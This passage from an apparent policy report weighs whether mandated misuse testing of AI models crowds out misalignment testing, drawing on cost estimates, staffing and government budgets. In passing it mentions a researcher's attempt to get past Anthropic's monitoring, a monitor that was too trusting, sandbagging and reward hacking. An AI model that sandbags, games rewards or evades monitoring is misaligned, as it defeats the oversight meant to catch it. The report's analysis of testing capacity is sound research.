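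Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site with legal authority. Embedded AI evaluators would at first depend on a contract and a chief executive's promise. Under the proposal, they would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body only as the system matures. Until then, a company that disliked its evaluators' findings could decline to renew the agreement.

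## Where the money, staff and testing time go

Money probably doesn't limit misalignment testing at the largest AI companies. People who work at these companies have suggested that the testing in recent state laws would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. Misuse and misalignment tests both also need skilled engineers, access to unreleased models and time before a release, which are harder to get.

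Without a developer's own record of spending and staff for each type of risk, outsiders have to infer the split from rough estimates, public budgets and job adverts.

### What testing costs a developer

In late 2025, Scott Alexander estimated what laws such as California's SB 53 would cost developers in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He put METR's annual budget at $5 million and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself because companies pay higher salaries than non-profits. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most a thousandth of that.

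Alexander then asked people at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1% of training costs. That would be at least $250 million on his forecast for GPT-6. He thought later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

These are one writer's estimates, and METR has taken on much larger projects since Alexander made them. He was discussing tests for hacking and biological weapons, but METR works mainly on autonomy and Apollo on deception, so his $25 million is closer to the cost of the testing that a misuse mandate might displace. If that figure is even roughly right, a developer that cut this testing to pay for weapons tests would save a trivial sum.

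Rohit Krishnan argued in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, that Alexander had left out the largest burden of safety work, which is the delay it causes elsewhere in a company. He said the 1–2% figure holds only if a company can keep safety work separate from everything else, which no organisation can. Coordinating with evaluators slows other people down. His example was Facebook's legal department, which he put at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He believed the department slowed the business by far more than that, but accepted that it might also prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay.

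Alexander replied that his tenfold increase already covered this friction, so adding more would count it twice. In the exchange on Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan was willing to accept 1–2% as an insider's view of the extra cost. But he said Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while Krishnan himself saw it as a limit on how fast an organisation can move.

A rich company can pay for friction and continue both kinds of testing if the friction only adds expense, but extra money helps much less if the friction slows work down. American schools found this when their budgets grew but the school day didn't. Krishnan gave no measurement of how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down. Still, Alexander's own contacts had named delay as a major problem, so the two writers were closer on this point than their argument suggests.

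One reader of Krishnan's post doubted that the laws would change much, saying that the leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. The reader added that compliance work for the EU's AI Act was mostly applied research on evaluations, which staff were generally happy to do. If so, the laws require less than these companies would do anyway and do not displace other work.

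### The price of a single test

Leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that testers need harder ones, which are expensive to build. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying the flaws for a 100-flaw test would cost $5 million to $10 million.

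One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would save the money spent on buying them, but it would mean running a capable hacking model against real systems, which is how the worst accidents of summer 2026 happened.

Human uplift trials mainly use people's time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took more than 1,200 participant-weeks. A developer repeating such a trial on its next model has to recruit new novices, because the earlier ones have already learned the techniques.

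Misalignment tests can be much cheaper. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical expert costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the three weeks that METR's David Rein spent trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring would cost about $20,000, less than half the price of the cheapest unpublished flaw. This figure leaves out preparation, computing power and Anthropic's staff time, and METR's pay may differ from the government's.

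| Type of test | Example | Main expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trial | 153 novices over eight weeks | Participants, specialists, laboratory |
| Hard hacking test | Unpublished flaws at $50,000–$100,000 each | Flaws, computing power |
| Automated misalignment test | 54,218 replayed coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra | Engineers to build it, computing power |
| Expert attack on a company's monitoring | One METR researcher for three weeks | Staff time, about $20,000 at US government rates |

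Once engineers have built an automated misalignment test, the developer can rerun it on each new model. IFP similarly expects most of the early work in government testing to go into building tests, which can then run for many years before they need major updates.

Both kinds of testing seem to need evaluation engineers continually, because models outgrow hacking benchmarks and misalignment tests lose value once models can recognise them. The same engineers could work on either kind of test. Misuse tests also use virologists, novices and unpublished software flaws, which misalignment tests don't need. A law that makes a developer buy more of these mostly requires money, which the developer has.

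### The running cost of safeguards

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's classifiers for biological weapons account for around 5% of its total inference costs, meaning what it spends on running models for users. This spending is on a safeguard rather than on evaluation. It grows with sales because the classifiers check every exchange, whereas Anthropic tests a model a limited number of times.

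Counting the cost of running misuse safeguards as testing would greatly overstate spending on misuse testing. If a company spent $10 billion a year on inference and classifiers cost 5% of that, they would cost $500 million, or 20 times Alexander's estimate for a developer's testing. Misalignment safeguards can also be expensive to run, as OpenAI's new controls on training show.

The law doesn't explain Anthropic's spending on classifiers either. In May 2025, when no mandate yet applied, the company switched on its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4 under its own policy.

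### Should the same people work on misalignment?

Anthropic needed staff for the stronger safeguards, and its recruitment started an argument about where such people would do the most good. Dave Orr, who leads the company's Safeguards team, advertised the jobs in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. He wanted machine learning experts to build systems that detect dangerous requests and resist attempts to bypass them.

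One reader replied that most people who could do this job could reduce more risk by working on misalignment. The reader considered misuse the smaller danger and thought companies were much closer to solving it for models they run on their own servers. Safeguards on those servers don't prevent misuse of stolen models or of models that anyone can download, which the reader judged to be 6 to 12 months behind the best. The reader expected most of the remaining risk to come from other companies' models and doubted that Anthropic's safeguards would reduce it, but thought a discovery about misalignment might improve safety at several companies.

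Orr agreed that alignment work was extremely important but disputed the claim that safeguards don't spread. He had worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind, where Anthropic's actions had influenced his work. He also said that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. His reply answers the point about other large companies, but not the one about downloadable models, whose users can leave a classifier out.

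Another participant thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods might also help against misalignment. The benefit might be comparable to joining Anthropic's alignment science team for someone who deliberately looked for such uses. But the participant still advised people mainly concerned about misalignment to choose the alignment team by default.

Some of Anthropic's teams work on several kinds of risk, which supports the claim that skills transfer. On its Alignment Science Blog, the company introduced a ten-person Safeguards Research Team that would develop ways to monitor models for both misuse and misalignment. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, lists bioweapons, large cyberattacks and self-improvement among the abilities that the Frontier Red Team investigates. Other jobs are narrower, such as one Anthropic advertised for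 an engineer to build tests of cyber, weapons and similar capabilities, with cyber as the main focus.

Using the same team for misuse and misalignment testing could make displacement less or more likely. An engineer who builds a monitor for weapons requests learns skills that also help to catch a deceptive model. But a manager can move that engineer to the weapons tests more easily if a regulator is waiting for the results. Separate teams, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would support, protect misalignment work better but lose some of the benefit of shared methods.

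The argument was about individual careers at a company that was hiring because of its own policy, so it isn't evidence that a law caused anyone to change jobs. Orr's advert also said that applicants needed no safety experience, so some recruits may have come from ordinary product work. Hiring those recruits would have taken nobody away from misalignment research.

### What governments spend

Public budgets are easier to examine than company ones. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its research covers misuse, alignment, control and autonomy. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

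The same package included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. This money is for protecting Britain from attacks, for instance through disease surveillance and medicines, so it is a poor measure of how much model testing the government pays for. But the package does show that spending on misuse can grow alongside the budget of an institute that also studies misalignment.

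The American centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director for months, as reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The $10 million would pay for 28 technical experts at IFP's rate if CAISI spent it on nothing else. IFP also counts a temporary government loan, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million for a minimal programme and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it.

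Congress has considered giving the federal AI security center more money. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

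CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has six teams. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists one for chemical and biological risks and one for cyber risks, but none for misalignment. The closest match is the Agent Security team, whose work covers "reward hacking", or models cheating to get a high score. No team was hiring when the centre updated the page on 30 September. If officials want more cyber tests, existing staff will have to drop other work, but the centre does little misalignment work that could be dropped.

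Only the EU's spending comes with a clear division by risk. In 2025 the AI Office offered €9.08 million for outside help with assessing models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes six contracts, five of them for specific risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* gives these amounts for the Code of Practice's four specified risks:

| Risk | Amount |
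|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million |
| CBRN weapons | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |

The three misuse contracts total €5 million, but loss of control receives as much funding as weapons. So a law that covers loss of control has created new public money for testing it. The same amount may buy less progress on loss of control, because weapons testers already have more to build on. FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the weapons contract (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Its partners include SecureBio, which supplies biology tests to AI companies, and Nemesys Insights, which worked on Amazon's uplift study. This was SecureBio's second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Government weapons tests therefore draw on a small group of biology specialists,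 few of whom would otherwise run sabotage tests.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which may make the unit better at scrutinising tests for hacking than tests for sabotage. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027, if the budget allows. Even if all the recruits joined the safety unit, it would be smaller than the 100 people the Code's drafters recommended.

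### What runs short before a release

Higher budgets don't quickly produce more evaluators. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that UK AISI can pay staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Developers can offer such packages, but a new engineer still needs time to learn the company's systems.

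Computing power is more flexible. IFP budgets it at only 8% of what a government centre would spend on staff and overheads, although some outside testers told Axios that computing costs were making the largest hacking tests unaffordable. A developer has far more computing power than its evaluators use, so it can run misuse and misalignment tests together if it is willing to divert a little from training or serving customers.

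Outside testers are also short of access and time. Some told Axios that they used to get weeks with a new model and now get days. Several often share a single connection to the model, and their total use is capped. If a hacking evaluator shares a connection with a group like Apollo, thousands of hacking attempts could use up much of the cap and leave room for fewer deception tests. That would be direct displacement, but the developer could end it by raising the cap.

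Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing periods were short and access was limited because testers depended on AI companies' goodwill. A mandate could help if it guaranteed access for every kind of test, but if it covered only weapons and hacking tests, misalignment evaluators would have to compete for the remaining access.

| Resource | Do misuse and misalignment tests share it? | Can a developer get more within weeks? |
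|---|---|---|
| Biology specialists, trial participants, unpublished flaws | No | Mostly, by paying |
| Evaluation engineers | Yes | Rarely |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes, by taking it from training or customers |
| Access to the unreleased model | Yes | Yes, by raising limits |
| Days before release | Partly, because tests can run side by side | Only by starting earlier or delaying the release |

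A shortage of evaluation engineers is the most likely reason that required misuse tests would displace misalignment and autonomy tests inside a company. The time left before release matters most when a test finds a problem, because the same few people then have to investigate the result, fix the problem and run the test again.

### Could AI make compliance cheap?

If AI systems could do the engineers' work, the shortage might ease. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) predicts that future AI agents will do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. These tasks include running safety benchmarks, attacking other models to find weaknesses, watching for incidents, filing transparency reports and writing to regulators. As a cost comparison, the paper cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory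 tasks.

The prediction covers only work done on a computer, so it excludes tasks such as guarding a data centre. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger remaining costs than the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that automation will bring the cost of compliance close to zero.

The same distinction suggests that automation would help misalignment testing more than some misuse testing. An AI agent can build a simulated office, run a model through it thousands of times and read the transcripts. It can't replace the novices in a laboratory trial, because the trial measures what people can do. If the law required many such trials, they would still be slow and expensive, but they would take fewer engineers away from misalignment testing because agents would do more of the engineering.

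An AI agent that tests other AI for misalignment might share the faults it is looking for, or might be too trusting, as one of Anthropic's monitors was. People would still have to check a sample of the results, which requires the same scarce experts. Weapons tests have a similar problem, since an agent could overlook sandbagging.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which some AI rules would take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at low cost. This would protect small companies from expensive rules and reduce the harm from regulating too early. Its effect on displacement would largely depend on how legislators wrote it. If each type of test had its own trigger, companies could be required to run automatically scored hacking tests well before they had to test for deception, because a regulator could more easily confirm that the hacking tests worked.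 A single trigger for all the tests would avoid that gap but delay the hacking requirement until the deception tests were ready.
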